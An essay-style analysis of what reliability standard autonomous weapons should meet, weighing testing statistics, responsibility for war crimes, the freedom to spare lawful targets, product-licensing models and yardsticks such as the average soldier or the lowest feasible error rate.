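A military can test software on thousands of vehicles before deploying it. If the software makes no mistakes on 3,000 civilian vehicles, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. No military could establish this about a particular soldier, who would get tired or begin to recognise the test.

This is an advantage, but it calls for a stricter standard, since a force that could have found a fault by testing has little excuse for not knowing about it. The figure also applies only to vehicles and surroundings like those in the test, which is a serious limit given Shaya's radar results. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden of showing that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war on opponents of a ban, and the burden of proving other objections on its supporters. That seems fair for testing,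 because makers and armies have the weapons and the data.

### Blame and deterrence

Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could justly be blamed if an advanced autonomous weapon committed a war crime, such as bombing soldiers who had clearly surrendered. In his view, neither the designers, who built the machine to act in ways they can't predict, nor the commander, who could not control it, would be responsible, and a machine can't be punished. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

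Simpson and Müller reply by comparing these weapons to child soldiers. A warlord who arms children can't escape blame by saying that they made some of their own decisions, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, reaches a similar conclusion from a real crime. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, the American soldier Steven Green and others raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. The army had enlisted Green despite a criminal record, and his superiors kept him on duty after he listed his interests on a mental health screening form as "None other than killing Iraqis".

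Schieman argues that Green's guilt and his superiors' guilt are largely independent. The superiors were to blame for leaving an armed man on duty when the evidence showed he couldn't be trusted to kill only lawful targets. They would have been equally to blame if Green had been a machine that nobody could punish. Schieman thinks autonomous weapons will increase this responsibility, because commanders will need the competence to foresee how a complicated product might fail.

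Deterrence is a separate problem. Fear of a court martial can make a soldier more careful, but it has no effect on software. The best reply is that software has no motive to break the rules, so the law needs to deter the people who do, such as a company that wants to sell a weapon before finishing its tests or a commander who is impatient to launch. That requires making them legally accountable, for instance by ending weapon makers' protection from liability, as Cummings proposes.

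### The freedom to spare a lawful target

The law never obliges anyone to attack a lawful target. For this reason, *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against weapons that strike when no operator can intervene, even if those weapons follow the law better than people do.

One of their examples comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he no longer saw the man as a "Fascist" but as a fellow creature. Scharre's team in Afghanistan similarly let the girl with the goats go, although she was scouting for the Taliban.

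Shany and Shereshevsky think the ability to choose matters more than compassion. A soldier may hold fire for moral reasons or on a whim, so the person in his sights can still hope to live. An autonomous weapon removes that possibility, and it might also attack every lawful target it finds, whereas human forces attack only some.

Heller replies that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this as a problem for arguments based on compassion. It is also a problem for their own argument, because a soldier who is free to do better than his orders is also free to do worse. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would be weaker against weapons that spared people as humans sometimes do, though they see few signs that states plan to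 build any.

Many accepted weapons allow no last-minute decision to spare someone either. Nobody can recall an artillery shell because the man below is holding up his trousers. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some objections based on responsibility, dignity and human agency do not show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and established ones. A commander can also show some mercy in advance, for instance by ordering the trench drone not to attack anyone who looks like a child. But he can do this only for cases he foresees, and nobody would have foreseen the man holding up his trousers.

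The objection does reveal a gap in any comparison of error rates. A test that counts false alarms and misses would record Orwell's decision as a miss. A drone that shot the man would score better than Orwell, so the score can't be the whole standard for weapons that attack people. The gap matters less for a munition that attacks armoured vehicles, because their crews are usually out of sight and a soldier would have less occasion to spare them.

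Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of why many people find these weapons grotesque. They argue that soldiers on both sides in effect agree to become targets, but only for attackers who can understand the value of a human life. A machine can't, they say, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it could die. A machine can wait because it has no life to lose, but on this view that also makes it unfit to kill. One could reply that the person who launches the weapon understands what a life is worth, as the crew of a long-range missile does. In any case, the agreement covers only soldiers, not the passengers on a bus, so it can't determine how certain the munition must be that a vehicle isn't a bus.

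### Four other comparisons

If a soldier is a poor model for the munition, another model may be better. Each model in the table suggests a different rule.

| Model | Rule it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A munition with a known error | Launch only where the expected mistakes are acceptable | The error rate changes with the surroundings |
| A landmine | Answer for everything that could set the weapon off until it expires, so keep the area small and the time short | A munition can recognise far more than weight, and it moves |
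| A subordinate under command | Send only a weapon whose competence is proven, limit its duties, and answer for what it does | A subordinate can ask questions, object and share the blame |
| A safety-critical product | License each model for stated conditions at a required level of reliability | The people at risk live under another government |

The first model suits simple weapons best. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their search area. Most of them can't distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one. If one destroys a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever fired it into an area with civilian transmitters. The model is less suitable for a weapon that recognises images. A shell's misses scatter around the aiming point, so a commander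 can protect a school by aiming farther away. But an image-recognising weapon can mistakenly hit anything that looks like a target, wherever it is.

The landmine model matches the ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation. The model would be too strict if it led to the same total ban that many states have accepted for anti-personnel mines, since a well-tested munition spares most civilian vehicles. The subordinate model adds the duty to find out whether someone is fit for a task before assigning it, a duty that Green's superiors neglected.

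### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller developed the product model in the most detail. They use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable a system must be. This level depends on what the system costs, what it is worth, how bad its failures would be and who would suffer them. For a bridge, it might specify a maximum load of 5 tons. The engineer must build the bridge to that level, an inspector must check it, and drivers must keep within the limit. If a 7-ton lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If a flood expected only once in 300 years brings it down, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

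For some products, a single failure is weak evidence that the product is unacceptable. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients should suffer hallucinations from an anti-malarial drug. One patient who hallucinates doesn't show that the drug exceeds that rate, so regulators need figures for everyone who takes it, and they license the drug as a type. The same method suits identical munitions, because the record of all a model's strikes might show that it is unacceptable when one destroyed bus would not. The drug company may still owe compensation to patients who are harmed, even if it did not wrong them by selling the drug, and a force could likewise owe compensation for a strike that nobody is to blame for.

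Simpson and Müller set two conditions for an autonomous weapon, and the stricter one determines the tolerance level:

- It must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would.
- The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

A force therefore can't justify extra risk to civilians by pointing out that the weapon keeps its own soldiers safe.

The weapon has been compared to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. The comparison holds only if the weapon's attacks replace human ones. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 4 per cent of them hit civilians. If the weapon errs in only 3 per cent of attacks but makes 2,000 of them because they cost the force so little, the number of mistaken attacks rises from 40 to 60. The first condition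 concerns the overall risk to civilians, so this weapon would probably fail it despite its lower error rate per attack.

Simpson and Müller also have to account for unequal risks. They discuss an example by the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but a million people face five times their original risk. Simpson and Müller agree that the second policy is objectionable because it endangers some people to protect others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection if the weapons reduce the risk to enemy civilians, even though they remove all risk to the force's own soldiers.

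But the risk may not fall for every group of civilians. Suppose 10,000 people in a district each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from mistaken human attacks, so 10 deaths are expected. The munition cuts the risk to 1 in 9,000 for 9,000 of them, but it sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, so the other 1,000, who are farmers, face a risk of 1 in 200. Expected deaths fall to 6, but the farmers' risk rises fivefold. Using the munition would then have the same structure as the policy Simpson and Müller reject. Because software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kinds of object, a licence should require lower risk for each recognisable group, as well as for civilians on average.

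### Wood on reliability

In his 2024 essay, Wood argues that reliability depends as much on the task, the place and the user as on the weapon, whereas the comparisons so far treat it as a property of the weapon. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps clearing the sand out. An autonomous weapon depends on more people, and Wood estimates that a robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and a weapons specialist to keep it working.

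He concludes that we should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than compare machines directly with soldiers. For the brigade, that means comparing its crews using the munition with the same crews using, say, artillery and a spotter. Trumbull's school bus example supports this view, because the operator greatly reduced the share of buses among the marked objects just by choosing when and where the munition flew.

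Wood is right that no single number describes a weapon's reliability, but a force can measure reliability for a particular task, place and crew, and it must do so before comparing the weapon with a human soldier. His argument also leaves open how reliable the weapon needs to be. And even a skilled crew can't help a munition after jamming has cut the link.

There is also a risk that every failure will be classed as misuse, and then no record of failures could count against the weapon. Blaming the user is fair for a missile that homes on the strongest signal, because anyone can understand that rule. It is less fair for image software whose mistakes even its makers can't foresee. Wood says that a system must be predictable to be reliable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting. If a typical brigade commander can't tell which civilian vehicles the munition will attack, then by Wood's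 test it isn't reliable in his hands.

### Four yardsticks

Suppose, using invented figures, that the munition attacks 60 of every 2,000 civilian vehicles it examines. Whether it passes depends on the standard applied. The table assumes that all the attackers hit the same share of armoured vehicles.

| Yardstick | Civilian vehicles attacked per 2,000 | Does the munition pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average soldier | 100 | Yes |
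| The best soldier | 40 | No |
| The best available weapon | 20 | No |
| The lowest error achievable | 10 | No |

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* adopts Arkin's standard that an autonomous weapon must perform better than the average soldier but need not be morally perfect. If the only alternative to the munition is an average soldier, using the munition saves 40 civilian vehicles, and refusing to use it would be hard to justify. But the average includes soldiers who are exhausted, angry or afraid for their lives, and armies already try to reduce the mistakes those conditions cause. A weapon that does worse than the average soldier should probably never replace one, but doing better shows only that the weapon deserves further consideration.

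The standard of the best soldier doesn't allow those excuses. It helps in plain cases, because a weapon that attacks a bus any alert soldier would recognise has a fault that its average performance may hide. But requiring every weapon to meet this standard in all cases could lead to more deaths. No army has only its best soldiers, so rejecting a weapon that falls short of them could mean sending average soldiers, who might make more mistakes than the weapon.

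Comparing the munition with the best available weapon avoids that problem because it considers what the force could actually use instead. It also fits the legal duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, proposes a less demanding version, in which states must use autonomous weapons if they follow the laws of war as well as the *average* human-controlled system, such as a drone, partly because this would spare soldiers psychological harm and guilt. But drones in Afghanistan once did far worse than crewed aircraft, so matching them could have been a very low standard. The comparison has to include every weapon that could do the job. It can still be too lenient if all of them are bad, so a force also needs a minimum level of certainty.

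Simpson and Müller's second condition holds an autonomous weapon to the lowest feasible error rate. This takes account of how machines differ from people, since a maker can add another sensor to a munition but nobody can give a soldier a second pair of eyes that see heat. Without the word "feasible", the condition would require a force to keep spending as long as any improvement was possible, and to leave the munition in storage while engineers worked on the next version. The word also makes the condition somewhat vague. If a second sensor would cut the mistakes from 60 to 20 and the force can afford it, the munition shouldn't fly without one, even though it already makes fewer mistakes than the average soldier.
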